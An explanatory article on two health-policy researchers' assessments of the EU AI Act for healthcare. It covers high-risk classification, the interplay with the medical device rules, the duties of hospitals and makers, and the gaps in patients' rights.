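# Hannah van Kolfschooten and Janneke van Oirschot on the final EU AI Act and healthcare

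## What did van Kolfschooten and van Oirschot write, and about which law?

The EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on AI systems. It entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. The same rules cover every sector, and there is no separate chapter for healthcare. Hannah van Kolfschooten, a health lawyer, and Janneke van Oirschot, a researcher then at the non-profit Health Action International (HAI), argued during the negotiations that health deserved more attention than legislators were giving it. After the European Parliament adopted the final text, they published two assessments of it, a fact sheet in April 2024 and an article in the journal *Health Policy* that September. They welcome the new safety and quality rules for medical devices that use AI, but they think the Act gives patients few rights of their own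 and that much health AI will reach people with almost no oversight.

### The authors and Health Action International

Van Kolfschooten taught and did research at the University of Amsterdam from 2019 to 2025, and earned a doctorate there on EU regulation of AI in healthcare and its consequences for patients' rights. She now works at the University of Basel. Her profile page there, *Hannah van Kolfschooten*, also lists advisory roles at the World Health Organization (WHO) and on the European Commission's AI Act Advisory Forum, and legal consultancy for Health Action International (HAI). Van Oirschot's background is in health sciences and global health. She joined HAI in 2019 and coordinated its AI and Medicines project from 2021, according to her HAI staff page, *Janneke van Oirschot*.

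Health Action International (HAI) works mainly on medicines. According to its own history, a group of medicine policy experts founded it in 1981 to counter the pharmaceutical industry's growing influence, and in 2001 it campaigned against advertising prescription-only medicines directly to European consumers. It accepts no money from drug companies, a rule it sets out in its *Financial Information*.

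Grants paid for Health Action International's AI work. *The EU Artificial Intelligence Act (2024)*, van Kolfschooten and van Oirschot's *Health Policy* article, lists two funders for van Oirschot's project: the European AI & Society Fund, a joint initiative of European foundations, and the EU's own Health and Digital Executive Agency. Van Kolfschooten had no funding to declare. Both declare no competing interests and state that the funders had no role in the content. The fund's page on its grantee, *Health Action International (HAI)*, lists €270,000 from April 2021 and €114,990 from July 2024. Under the first grant, HAI led advocacy for a wider high-risk category in health, which the two authors also wanted from the law. This matters little for their reading of the Act's provisions, which anyone can check against the text, but rather more for their judgments of how serious a gap is.

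### The AI Act and the medical device rules

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, adopted its position in December 2022, and the European Parliament adopted its own in June 2023. The two reached a deal in December 2023. According to European Sources Online, Parliament endorsed the Act on 13 March 2024, the Council endorsed it on 21 May, and it was published on 12 July. The fact sheet therefore came out when only linguistic corrections remained, and the article came out after the Act was published. The EU has since amended the Act through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the high-risk rules. Both assessments concern the 2024 text.

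The Act works by tiers: the higher the risk of a system, the stricter the rules. Van Kolfschooten and van Oirschot sort health AI into the tiers like this:

| Tier | Examples from health | Consequence under the 2024 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Social scoring of people for health benefits | Nobody may market or use it |
| High risk | AI that supports clinical decisions; triage of emergency patients | Risk management, data governance, human oversight, conformity assessment and other duties |
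| Low risk | Wellbeing chatbots; sensors that detect wandering in care homes | Transparency duties, and measures to make staff literate in AI |
| Minimal risk | Hospital administration; AI in drug research | No requirements |

Van Kolfschooten and van Oirschot use "low-risk" for the tier that other writers call "limited risk". A conformity assessment is the check, before sale, that a product meets the legal requirements. General-purpose AI models, such as a large language model that takes clinical notes, have separate rules on technical documentation and on disclosing what data went into training. Extra rules apply to the most powerful of these models.

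Under the Act, a person's or organisation's duties depend on their role. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer, such as a hospital or doctor, uses a system under its own authority. The European Commission's 2021 proposal called deployers "users". Most duties fall on providers, which are usually technology companies, but a hospital can become a provider too. During the COVID-19 outbreak, several hospitals put into service triage systems they had trained on their own patients' data. Under the Act, a hospital that builds such a tool for itself takes on the provider's duties.

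Before the AI Act, the EU already regulated medical software through the Medical Devices Regulation (MDR, Regulation (EU) 2017/745), which covers software whose maker intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis, monitoring, prediction or treatment of disease. A related regulation, the IVDR, covers tests on samples such as blood and tissue. The MDR does not cover lifestyle and wellbeing software, or general-purpose software, even when it is used in a hospital.

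The MDR ranks devices by risk in classes I, IIa, IIb and III. The maker of a class I device generally certifies it alone. From class IIa upwards a notified body has to take part, meaning an independent organisation with official authority to carry out conformity assessments. For software the decisive provision is Rule 11, which van Oirschot and Ooms (2022), in *Interpreting the EU Artificial Intelligence Act for the Health Sector*, take apart step by step:

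- Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or therapy starts in class IIa. It moves to IIb if such a decision could cause serious deterioration or lead to surgery, and to III if it could cause death or irreversible harm.
- Software that monitors bodily processes is also IIa, or IIb where changes in a vital sign could put the patient in immediate danger.
- All other software is class I.

A device's class depends heavily on the purpose its maker states. Van Oirschot and Ooms give the example of an app that predicts ovulation from body temperature and menstruation days. The app belongs in class I if the maker offers it to people who want to conceive, but a different rule puts it in class IIb if the maker offers it as contraception. The class also affects how the AI Act treats a device because, broadly, an AI device that needs a notified body under the MDR is also a high-risk AI system.

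### From lobbying to legal analysis

Van Oirschot wrote that report in February 2022 with her HAI colleague Gaby Ooms, and the joint texts built on it. The two analysed the Commission's proposal and objected mainly that its line between high and low risk is arbitrary in health. They argued that risk depends on where and how people use a system, and that a maker's declared purpose is a poor guide to that. They recommended impact assessments and outside audits for all AI in the health sector, a new "Healthcare" heading in the proposal's list of high-risk uses, and a public database that would include low-risk systems and the institutions using them. They also worried about enforcement, because the number of AI devices was growing while the number of notified bodies available to review them was falling.

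Van Kolfschooten had already criticised the absence of health from the proposal in a *BMJ* opinion piece in July 2021. Her first joint text with van Oirschot on the Act, *Call for Action* (van Kolfschooten and van Oirschot, 2022), appeared on HAI's website in June 2022. It reports that members of the European Parliament (MEPs) had tabled 3,312 amendments, including several of HAI's proposals. HAI had proposed placing every health-related AI system in the high-risk tier, giving patients a right to object to automated decisions, and writing the WHO's 1948 definition of health, which includes social wellbeing, into the law.

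On 18 August 2022, the news site Euractiv published van Kolfschooten and van Oirschot's short opinion piece, *Health protection is non-negotiable in the AI Act negotiations*. They addressed it to MEPs, who were soon to negotiate and vote on the amendments. They argue that the proposed Act neglects the risks of health AI to patients' health and fundamental rights, and that MEPs should not trade health protection away.

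In April 2023 the two joined Pin Lean Lau of Brunel University London in leading a joint statement on health inequalities for the EU Health Policy Platform. The statement, *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Health Outcomes for Key Populations*, is about groups who already get worse care, among them people with disabilities, undocumented migrants and Roma. Some of the requests went beyond the AI Act, such as a fundamental rights assessment inside the MDR's approval procedure for AI devices and a way for patients to contest an AI system's decisions. The endorsers included the European branch of the International Diabetes Federation and PICUM, a network that works on the rights of undocumented people.

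Health Action International's two-page fact sheet *Unpacking the AI Act* (April 2024) sets out the Act's strengths and weaknesses under six headings, from risk classification to public oversight. Overall, the authors consider the Act a step forward for patients but find that it leaves healthcare out of several of its protections. One of their remaining criticisms is that it does not define health. The short format makes the sheet somewhat less precise than the article. The sheet puts all AI-based medical devices in the high-risk tier, whereas the article limits this to devices that need third-party assessment, in general class IIa and above.

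The four-page *Health Policy* article is the fullest statement of their view. It is meant to tell developers, health professionals and public health authorities what the Act requires of them. Their central claim is that a horizontal law needs further guidelines to meet the needs of healthcare. Van Kolfschooten conceived and drafted the article, and van Oirschot reviewed and edited it. It is a legal analysis with no empirical study, so their warning that thin oversight of low-risk systems may let ineffective or harmful products spread is a prediction based on the wording of the law and other people's research. Their requests are also more modest than in 2022, when they asked MEPs for amendments. With the text fixed, they asked EU bodies for guidance and standards.

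### Why they treat health as a special case

In the Euractiv piece, van Kolfschooten and van Oirschot give four reasons why AI in health is unlike AI elsewhere: people's health is at stake, people who need care are vulnerable, the collection of health data has grown dramatically, and health data have a long history of bias.

Their main example is skin cancer. A developer can train an AI system on thousands of images of healthy and cancerous skin, and the system then looks for the same patterns in a new patient's lesion. If the images are poor or do not represent the people who will later use the system, it will misdiagnose some of those people, which can injure or kill them. They are especially concerned about racial bias. They return to this in the joint statement, where Lau and colleagues note that skin-cancer tools have performed worse for people of colour, and that software for predicting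 heart disease may work less well for women because the training data contained too few of them.

The example of an AI system that assesses skin lesions makes a good case for rules on training data, but it is weaker evidence that the proposed Act overlooked health, because the proposal already covered such systems. Six months earlier, Van Oirschot and Ooms had classed such an app as a class IIa device, which made it high-risk under the Commission's proposal and subject to data governance requirements. The other example is stronger evidence. Public health officials can use AI to track an epidemic through people's Google searches for flu symptoms, and may then distribute care resources based on the results. The software doesn't diagnose patients, so it is probably not a medical device, and the proposal would have left its accuracy unregulated.

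Biased data and people in a weak position are just as much a problem in policing or welfare, so they don't set healthcare apart. But those fields are on the Act's high-risk list, and van Kolfschooten and van Oirschot's stronger point is that most of healthcare was not.

### The demands of 2022 and the Act of 2024

The Euractiv piece ends with demands to MEPs, and comparing them with the final text shows roughly how much the law changed.

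Legislators partly met the demand for more health uses in the high-risk tier. Van Oirschot and Ooms counted one use relevant to health in the proposal, the dispatching of emergency services. The final list, in Annex III of the Act (European Union, 2024), keeps this and adds the classification of emergency calls, the triage of emergency patients, and risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. It also names healthcare among the public services for which an authority might use AI to decide who is eligible. Much of this was in Parliament's version by June 2023, when Health Action International's *European Parliament Plenary Vote on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023) recommended a vote in favour. HAI also asked then for the list to include all systems that process sensitive health data and systems that track people's movements in home care and long-term care, but neither is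 on the final list. Legislators also did not accept the much larger request from June 2022 to treat all health-related AI as high-risk.

It is hard to say how much of the change HAI brought about. The claim that MEPs took up its proposals comes from HAI itself, and with more than 3,000 amendments proposed, other groups may well have wanted the same things.

Van Kolfschooten and van Oirschot also wanted high-risk AI to undergo a fundamental rights impact assessment that takes risks to health into account. The proposal did not require such an assessment, but Article 27 of the final Act does, which partly meets this demand too. The duty applies only to some deployers, mainly public bodies and private bodies that provide public services. It also covers only uses listed in Annex III, so an AI medical device does not trigger it unless the device also has a listed use.

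The call for a complete ban on AI systems that disadvantage groups because of their health status was at most partly met. The European Commission had proposed to ban social scoring, the rating of people by their behaviour or personal traits, but only when public authorities did it or had it done for them. The final ban also covers private actors, as Recital 31 of the AI Act makes clear. HAI had asked for this in June 2022 with health insurers in mind, but the Council of the European Union had already included it in its first compromise text in November 2021. The final list of banned practices does not include disadvantaging people on grounds of health as such. The AI Act still allows an insurer to use AI to estimate an applicant's health risk and set the premium accordingly, provided the system meets the high-risk requirements.

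Last, van Kolfschooten and van Oirschot urged MEPs to oppose amendments that would take health uses off the high-risk list or attach extra conditions to high-risk status. The legislators kept the emergency services entry but added extra conditions. Under the proposal, every listed system was high-risk. Article 6(3) of the final Act lets a provider avoid the high-risk requirements by arguing that a listed system poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The exception does not cover systems that profile individuals, so most insurance pricing and much patient triage probably remain high-risk.

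## Which healthcare AI counts as high-risk under the Act?

An AI system is high-risk under Article 6 of the AI Act if either a notified body has to assess the product before sale or the provider intends the system for one of the uses listed in Annex III. Van Kolfschooten and van Oirschot go through the categories in the second section of their *Health Policy* article and summarise the results in a table. Software that doesn't infer anything from its input is not an AI system, so a dosing calculator that applies a fixed formula probably falls outside the Act.

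### The steps of the test

The Act's bans come before the question of high risk, because a prohibited system does not need to be classified. Van Kolfschooten and van Oirschot mention the bans on social scoring for health benefits and on certain kinds of biometric surveillance. In *Navigating the European Union Artificial Intelligence Act for Healthcare* (2024), a commentary in *npj Digital Medicine*, Busch, Kather and colleagues point out that the ban on manipulative techniques does not affect lawful psychological treatment or physical rehabilitation if the patient has explicitly consented.

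Under the product route, a system is high-risk if it meets two conditions. First, it must be a product under one of the EU laws in Annex I, which include the MDR and the IVDR, or a safety component of such a product (the Digital Omnibus has since narrowed the term "safety component"). Second, that law must require a third-party conformity assessment. For medical devices, this generally means class IIa or higher. The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG, 2025), a body of member state representatives, explains in MDCG 2025-6, its joint guidance with the EU's Artificial Intelligence Board, that high-risk status under the Act does not move a device into a higher MDR class.

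Annex III, the basis of the listed-use route, covers eight areas, such as education and law enforcement. Healthcare is not one of them, but van Kolfschooten and van Oirschot find four health-related uses on the list. The most detailed official reading of these entries is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May 2026. It draws the lines roughly as follows:

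| Listed use | High-risk in the draft | Outside this listed use in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment and pricing in health and life insurance | Includes private long-term care insurance and health insurers under public law | Car and home insurance |
| Emergency calls and dispatch | Software that listens for signs of a life-threatening emergency and helps the call-taker classify the call | Software that only transcribes a poor-quality call |
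| Emergency patient triage | A chatbot that judges how urgent a mental health crisis is | Software that schedules medical appointments |
| Eligibility for public benefits and healthcare | Dividing limited home-care hours among eligible people; mammogram invitations that include an eligibility check | Finding people who need preventive care, if nobody uses the result to prioritise or exclude them |

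The Commission was expected to produce the draft guidelines by 2 February, according to the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, but they were late, and the consultation ran until 23 July. The compliance vendor Secure Privacy reports that the Commission intends to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026. It does not appear to have done so by early December. The final version will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the EU can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. Providers have some time, because the high-risk rules now apply from December 2027 for listed uses and from August 2028 for products.

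Van Kolfschooten and van Oirschot class most health AI that meets neither test for high-risk as low-risk. Their examples include apps that recommend a diet, sensors that record what people eat at home, and medical deepfakes, such as scans to which AI has added a tumour. Minimal-risk systems do not interact directly with individuals.

The Act regulates general-purpose models separately from these tiers. The rules for a large language model apply to the company that develops it, and a product built on the model goes through the same test as any other AI system. The paper's table therefore lists a model that produces synthetic patient data in the same row as one that searches for new drugs, although the products built on them may fall into different tiers.

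### Six systems put through the test

A commercial skin-lesion classifier is the simplest case. Its maker sells it to help diagnose cancer, so under Rule 11 it is at least a class IIa medical device. A notified body must therefore assess it, which makes it high-risk. An app that only stores photographs of moles for users to compare a year later would probably not be a medical device.

A triage tool for an emergency department is high-risk whether or not it is a medical device. If it assesses patients' clinical condition, it is probably a medical device, and a notified body must check it before sale. If it only orders the queue, without clinical assessment or diagnosis, the European Commission puts it on the listed-use route, where the provider alone does the check. If both the listed-use route and the product route for medical devices apply, MDCG gives precedence to the product route. Whether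 the tool is a medical device also determines which rights patients have.

Van Kolfschooten and van Oirschot treat apps that monitor mood and wellbeing as low-risk, which looks too simple. That holds if users type in how they feel and the maker claims no medical purpose. But the Act's list of high-risk uses also includes emotion recognition, meaning AI that infers emotions from biometric data. The Commission's draft gives the example of a smartwatch that detects the wearer's mood from voice or heart rate. The watch is high-risk even if only the wearer sees the result. Typed text is not biometric data, so the classification depends on what the app measures. Van Kolfschooten and van Oirschot do not mention emotion recognition as a listed use, whereas Busch and colleagues name it as one of their two healthcare examples.

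Whether a wandering detector in a care home is low-risk, as van Kolfschooten and van Oirschot say, depends on how it works and what its maker claims it does. A sensor that reports an open door or an empty bed has no medical purpose and is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. A camera that recognises residents by comparing their faces with a database might count as remote biometric identification, which is on the list. The Commission also treats some sorting of patients as high-risk biometric categorisation, and gives the example of a system that records patients' gait, infers disease from it and assigns them to early or advanced stages. Heartbeats and electrocardiograms count as biometric data too, so sorting residents by heart disease could also be high-risk. Many such products would be medical devices anyway, and the list matters most for those that no notified body assesses.

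The maker of a simple door sensor may not have to give residents even the information that the Act requires for low-risk systems. Article 50 requires transparency only for particular functions, such as conversing with people or generating images, and a door sensor does neither.

Van Kolfschooten and van Oirschot's table lists hospital scheduling software as minimal-risk, and the Commission's draft largely supports this. The draft leaves both appointment scheduling and software that estimates healing times for bed management outside the Act's high-risk entry on emergencies, because they arrange care without deciding who gets it. If a public hospital used such software to rank patients for scarce treatment, that use would be close to allocating home-care hours, which the Commission regards as high-risk.

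Van Kolfschooten and van Oirschot classify a language model that takes clinical notes as a general-purpose model. That classification determines the model developer's duties, but whether the note-taking product is high-risk depends on what it does. A product that only records the consultation is probably neither a medical device nor a listed high-risk use, while one that also proposes a diagnosis or treatment is probably a class IIa device. Busch and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about software that assigns diagnosis codes or structures radiology reports.

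If a provider presents a general-purpose AI system as suitable for almost any use, the European Commission will treat feasible high-risk uses as part of the system's intended purpose. Excluding those uses in the terms of service will not change this if the provider's marketing promotes them.

### Class I software and devices that hospitals build

Under Article 6(1), the paper's narrower wording on class I devices is correct, and the fact sheet's claim that all AI medical devices are high-risk is wrong. That mistake was common in 2024. *Navigating the EU AI Act* (Aboy, Minssen and Vayena, 2024), also in *npj Digital Medicine*, likewise classifies medical devices with AI as high-risk without an exception for class I.

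"Class IIa and above" is a slight simplification that Busch and colleagues also use. MDCG guidance adds class I devices that are sterile, have a measuring function or are reusable surgical instruments, because a notified body takes part in assessing them. For tests on blood and tissue, the high-risk group covers classes B, C and D, as well as sterile class A products. Software on its own is neither sterile nor a surgical instrument, so the additions matter mainly for AI inside hardware, and perhaps for some apps that measure.

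How much AI stays in class I is uncertain. According to the MDCG, most AI devices are in class IIa or above, or in class B or above for in vitro tests. The EU's 2025 guidance on software classes added a class I example, an app that turns symbols chosen by the user into speech. The consultancy OpenRegulatory dismissed this example as barely relevant to real products. But the ovulation app for people who want to conceive, which van Oirschot and Ooms put in class I in 2022, is a realistic product with a large potential market.

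The exception for hospital-built devices may matter more. Under Article 5(5) of the MDR, a health institution can make a device for its own use without a notified body under certain conditions. MDCG concludes that such a device is not high-risk under the AI Act, though the bans and some other duties still apply. A hospital that trains its own skin-lesion classifier can therefore avoid requirements that a company selling the same software would have to meet. The article doesn't mention this exception, so a reader could assume that a diagnostic tool built by a hospital is always high-risk.

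MDCG seems uneasy with the result, as it refers to the "inherent possible risks" of these devices and promises further guidance. The European Commission's 2026 draft addresses neither class I software nor hospital-built devices. It sets out one method for all the product laws in Annex I and leaves room for sector-specific guidance later. The draft does keep some products high-risk even though their makers can skip the notified body by following harmonised standards, but its examples are toys and machinery. Makers of ordinary class I devices can self-certify without following such standards, so this probably changes nothing for those devices.

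However, the European Commission writes in the draft that an emergency triage system within the listed use is still high-risk by that route when the product route does not apply. A triage tool that a hospital built for itself, as several did during the COVID-19 outbreak, would therefore remain high-risk despite MDCG's general answer on in-house devices. The same reasoning should cover a hospital's own system for sorting patients by gait, but not the skin-lesion classifier, which has no listed use.

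### The exemption for listed uses

Van Kolfschooten and van Oirschot present the four listed uses as high-risk without discussing the exemption in Article 6(3). A provider can rely on it if the system does at least one of the following:

- performs a narrow procedural task;
- improves the result of work that a person has already completed;
- detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
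- prepares for an assessment that someone else will make.

The exemption does not apply to the product route, so the maker of a class IIa device cannot use it. In the draft, the Commission reads the conditions narrowly. Adding a human reviewer is not enough to qualify, and a system that recommends an outcome in a particular case does more than preparatory work. A provider also cannot qualify by splitting a system into harmless-looking modules if their combined output influences the decision.

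One of the Commission's health examples is a system that summarises medical reports for an official who decides on healthcare benefits. It is exempt because it only condenses the reports and the official must still review the relevant information in them. Another system shows rescuers where casualties are and their body temperature, but it does not perform triage because it does not rank them by urgency.

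The exemption does not cover profiling, which includes using personal data to analyse or predict someone's health, so very little software that evaluates individual patients can qualify. Omitting the exemption therefore makes van Kolfschooten and van Oirschot's table overstate the list's reach mainly for translation, summarising and similar support tools. Busch and colleagues explain the exemption but use it to argue that diagnosis coding is unlikely to be high-risk, although coding software usually doesn't need an exemption because it has no listed use.

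The exemption also affects oversight, van Kolfschooten and van Oirschot's larger concern. The provider decides for itself whether its system qualifies, and nobody has to approve that decision before the system goes on sale. Under the 2024 text, the provider must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database, and authorities can overrule it and impose a fine.

### Risk to patients and the definition of a device

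Van Kolfschooten and van Oirschot's main objection to this scheme is that the risk to a patient does not depend on whether the law calls a product a medical device. In their fact sheet for Health Action International, they write that the Act will not secure the quality of surveillance and assistive technology in elderly care, apps for women's health and mental health, triage chatbots, or systems for public health surveillance. In the article, they add class I devices to the low-risk group and warn that ineffective products could also erode public trust in health AI.

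The wandering detector supports their case well. If it misses a resident with dementia who leaves at night, the resident can die, yet the AI Act does not require anyone to test its accuracy before sale. A skin-lesion classifier must pass an outside assessment even when a dermatologist checks every result. The difference comes from the purpose the maker states, which gives makers who want to avoid the stricter rules a reason to describe a product as supporting wellbeing.

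Van Kolfschooten and van Oirschot's list of products that fall outside the high-risk category is too broad. An app sold as a treatment for depression is a medical device, and so is a chatbot that suggests diagnoses to patients. Emergency triage chatbots are on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and apps that infer mood from heart rate are also on it under the Commission's draft. That leaves a smaller but still large group outside the category: text-based wellbeing chatbots, diet and fertility apps, many care-home sensors, and forecasting tools for public health.

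The Commission argues that keeping the high-risk list short spares most systems unnecessary burdens. It also notes that other EU laws on consumer protection, product safety and data protection still apply. This defence is reasonable for a diet app that gives generic advice, but weaker for the care-home sensor, because those laws lack the AI Act's requirements on representative training data and human oversight.

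The Commission cannot close the gap entirely by itself, because Article 7 lets it add uses to Annex III only within the eight existing areas. It could perhaps fit some care technology under access to essential services. Parliament and the Council would have to amend the Act to add the separate "Healthcare" heading that van Oirschot and Ooms proposed in 2022.

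## What duties and rights protect patients, and where do the authors see gaps?

The AI Act protects patients mainly through duties on the companies that make AI and on the hospitals and doctors that use it. It gives patients few rights, and most of those do not apply to AI medical devices.

### What makers and hospitals must do

A company that sells a high-risk system, such as software that reads lung scans, must fulfil most of its duties before the system is used with patients. It must run a risk management system, keep technical documentation, write instructions for hospitals, and build in automatic logs and ways for a person to oversee the software. The data it uses to train, tune and test the model must meet quality criteria. The system needs a conformity assessment and a CE marking, which shows that a product meets EU requirements. For medical devices, the notified body checks all this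 as part of the MDR assessment.

Van Kolfschooten and van Oirschot especially welcome the rules on data but find the wording of the requirements too loose. In their fact sheet for Health Action International, they point out that the Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy without defining the term. The Act also does not specify which groups count as vulnerable.

A hospital that builds its own high-risk system also has the provider's duties. Van Kolfschooten and van Oirschot do not mention that a hospital can also become a provider through software it has bought. Article 25, reproduced in full in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), applies the provider's duties to anyone who puts their own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives an ordinary system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. A hospital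 that retrains a scan reader on its own patients, in a way the maker had not planned for, might well be making a substantial modification. A hospital that adapts a general chatbot to rank emergency patients probably becomes the provider of a triage system.

Hospitals that only use a high-risk system have a shorter list of duties. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, part of its online edition of the Act, they must:

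- follow the provider's instructions;
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority;
- make sure that the input data, as far as they control them, are relevant and sufficiently representative;
- monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months.

If a hospital has reason to think the system may be dangerous even when staff follow the instructions, the hospital must stop using it and inform the provider and the authorities. The hospital must also immediately report serious incidents, including any death or serious harm to a person's health. All these duties apply to AI medical devices.

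Van Kolfschooten and van Oirschot call the deployer's obligations limited. Article 26 does not require a hospital to test a system's accuracy on its own patients before relying on it. This matters a good deal in medicine because a system that works well in one hospital may do worse in another with different patients. They also write that health professionals who use AI must comply as deployers. That is right for a doctor with an independent practice, but a radiologist on a hospital's staff probably uses the software under the hospital's authority, which makes the hospital the deployer.

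### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Some deployers must also assess what a system could do to people's fundamental rights. Article 27 binds not only public bodies and private providers of public services but also anyone who uses AI for credit scoring or for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. They have to complete the assessment before they first use the system. A public hospital that is about to introduce a triage tool would have to describe:

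- where in its intake process staff will use the tool;
- over what period and how often they will use it;
- which people and groups the tool is likely to affect;
- the specific risks of harm to those people, taking the provider's information into account;
- how staff will oversee the tool;
- what the hospital will do if a risk materialises, including its internal responsibilities and how people can complain.

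One risk for the fourth item is bias between men and women. Van Kolfschooten (2024), in *Towards an EU Charter of Digital Patients' Rights*, gives the example of software that detects cardiac arrest in emergency calls. She describes chest pain as typical for men and shortness of breath as typical for women. If developers give more weight to chest pain, the software will diagnose male callers more reliably.

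The hospital then uses a template from the Commission's AI Office to report the results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. In similar cases, it can rely on an earlier assessment or one by the provider. Since the 2026 amendments, it can also refer to its data protection assessment where the two overlap.

Van Kolfschooten and van Oirschot object that a deployer has to list risks but has no clear duty to judge whether they are acceptable or preventable. Article 27 supports their objection and is weaker than they suggest in one respect. They describe the assessment as including measures to mitigate potential harm, but the article requires measures to take once a risk has materialised. The authority receives the results but does not have to approve them. Under Article 27 alone, a hospital could report that its triage tool probably ranks some women too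 low and start using it the next day. Article 9 does require the provider to judge whether the remaining risk of its system is acceptable, but the provider knows much less than the hospital about the hospital's patients and staffing.

Their objection that the assessment covers only the first use is partly right. The deployer must update the assessment when it considers that one of the six elements has changed or is out of date. For example, a hospital that extends its triage tool from adults to children would have to revise the description of who is affected. But the Act sets no interval for review and relies on the deployer to notice changes.

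It is less clear whether private hospitals have to do the assessment. Recital 96 mentions healthcare as an area in which private bodies may provide public services. Van Kolfschooten and van Oirschot object that the meaning of "public service" differs between member states, so patients in heavily privatised systems may get less protection. This seems a fair worry, but their fact sheet overstates it by listing privatised hospitals and insurance companies as exempt. That is wrong for life and health insurers, as their later article makes clear, and doubtful for private hospitals. Van Kolfschooten notes, in a footnote about the Council of Europe's AI convention, that the Court of Justice interprets "public" broadly, which might bring in many health services.

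Neither text mentions a larger gap. Article 27 covers only listed uses, so a public university hospital that introduces AI to read scans does not have to assess how the AI affects fundamental rights. The *Health Policy* article includes this assessment in its table of duties for high-risk AI in general, so a reader would reasonably conclude that diagnostic devices require it. They would be exempt even if every private clinic counted as a public service.

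### What a patient can ask for

Article 26(11) requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them. Article 86 lets a person ask the deployer to explain the AI's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. Article 49 requires providers to register their systems in an EU database. Public authorities and those acting on their behalf must also register their use of these systems. These three provisions cover only the uses listed in Annex III. Most AI medical devices are high-risk because of Annex I instead, so none of the three applies to them. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* for the database confirm this for registration.

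In the fact sheet, van Kolfschooten and van Oirschot call the missing registration a major shortcoming, and they consider information especially important for medical devices because patients have to give informed consent. Their point about information is stronger, because the MDR's European device database, Eudamed, partly substitutes for the missing registration, though it does not show which hospitals use a device, while nothing similar replaces the duty to inform. The Act even gives employees more protection than patients here, because an employer must inform workers who will be subject to any high-risk system at work, whichever annex it falls under.

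The right to an explanation in Article 86 also requires that the deployer has taken a decision based on the system's output, and that the decision has legal effects or affects the person in a similarly significant way. Van Kolfschooten and van Oirschot write that the decision must also have a significantly adverse impact on health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act's wording is somewhat more generous, since the person need only *consider* the impact adverse. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, notes that Article 86 applies only where other EU law gives no such right. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, sometimes provides one.

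A patient can complain about any AI system, including a medical device. Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to believe that someone has infringed the Act may complain to the market surveillance authority, which must take the complaint into account in its work. The article does not entitle the patient to compensation or a ruling on the case. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* reports that the Commission's AI Office accepts complaints only about certain systems, so most complaints about health AI will probably go to national authorities.

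The Act does not give patients a right to refuse AI. Van Kolfschooten and van Oirschot note in particular that patients have no right to object when a health professional uses it to make a diagnosis.

### Three patients

The table shows what three people could expect once the postponed high-risk rules apply. It assumes that the mood app works with typed text and that its maker claims no medical purpose.

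| | Scan read by an AI device | Ranked by an emergency triage tool | Advised by a mood app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that AI is involved | No | Yes | Yes, if the app is a chatbot |
| Explanation of a decision | No | Yes, if the patient considers the effect adverse | No |
| Public registration | No | The tool, and its use by a public authority | No |
| Rights impact assessment | No | If the hospital is public or provides a public service | No |
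| Complaint to an authority | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The patient with the scan benefits from the most thorough check of the software, but the Act doesn't require the hospital to tell the patient that AI read the image. Informed consent partly makes up for this, because patients in every member state are entitled to enough information about a treatment to decide whether to go ahead. Whether that includes the use of AI probably depends on national law and on how much the AI contributed. In an interview with the University of Amsterdam, van Kolfschooten said that a doctor who doesn't understand how the AI works will find it difficult to inform the patient.

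Data protection law might give this patient a way to object. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing. It would not normally apply if a radiologist also examined the scan. But in the *SCHUFA* case of December 2023, the Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. In a *Medical Law Review* article, van Kolfschooten applies Article 22 to medicine and proposes a reading that strengthens patients' rights. On such a reading, a patient could perhaps object if the radiologist merely signed off the AI's result. But diagnosis is very different from lending, and a court may not extend the ruling to it.

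The emergency patient can demand more, but this may not help much at the time. The hospital must disclose that it uses the tool, but the Act does not give the patient a right to have a nurse decide instead, and an explanation will usually come after the wait. Informed consent probably adds little, because it applies to treatment and not to a place in the queue. If staff almost always follow the ranking, the patient might have a claim under Article 22 of the GDPR and could then also seek an explanation under that law.

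If the triage tool is also a medical device, the patient probably still has the rights to notice and an explanation, but this is not obvious. Van Kolfschooten and van Oirschot write that the right to an explanation covers emergency triage but not AI medical devices, and they do not discuss tools that are both. MDCG gives precedence to the product route, and the patient would lose both rights if that precedence extended to patients' rights. The recitals of Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus, suggest that it does not. They specify which conformity assessment applies to such a tool but still describe the tool as falling within a listed use, and the rights in Articles 26(11) and 86 depend on that listing.

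Someone who uses a mood app privately has almost no claims under the Act. They are not a deployer, and often nobody else is either, so there is no one to ask for an explanation. This is true even of an app that infers mood from heart rate, which the Commission's draft guidelines treat as high-risk, unless somebody such as a clinic bases a decision on the result. Rules on informed consent to treatment are also unlikely to help if no health professional is involved.

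Data protection law is more useful to this user. Information about someone's mood can be health data, and the user can ask for a copy of it or withdraw consent to its use. Van Kolfschooten questions how much this achieves, because the GDPR does not always require consent, and research shows that people often click to agree without reading the conditions. These rights concern the data and won't protect the user from bad advice.

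### The exemptions for security and research

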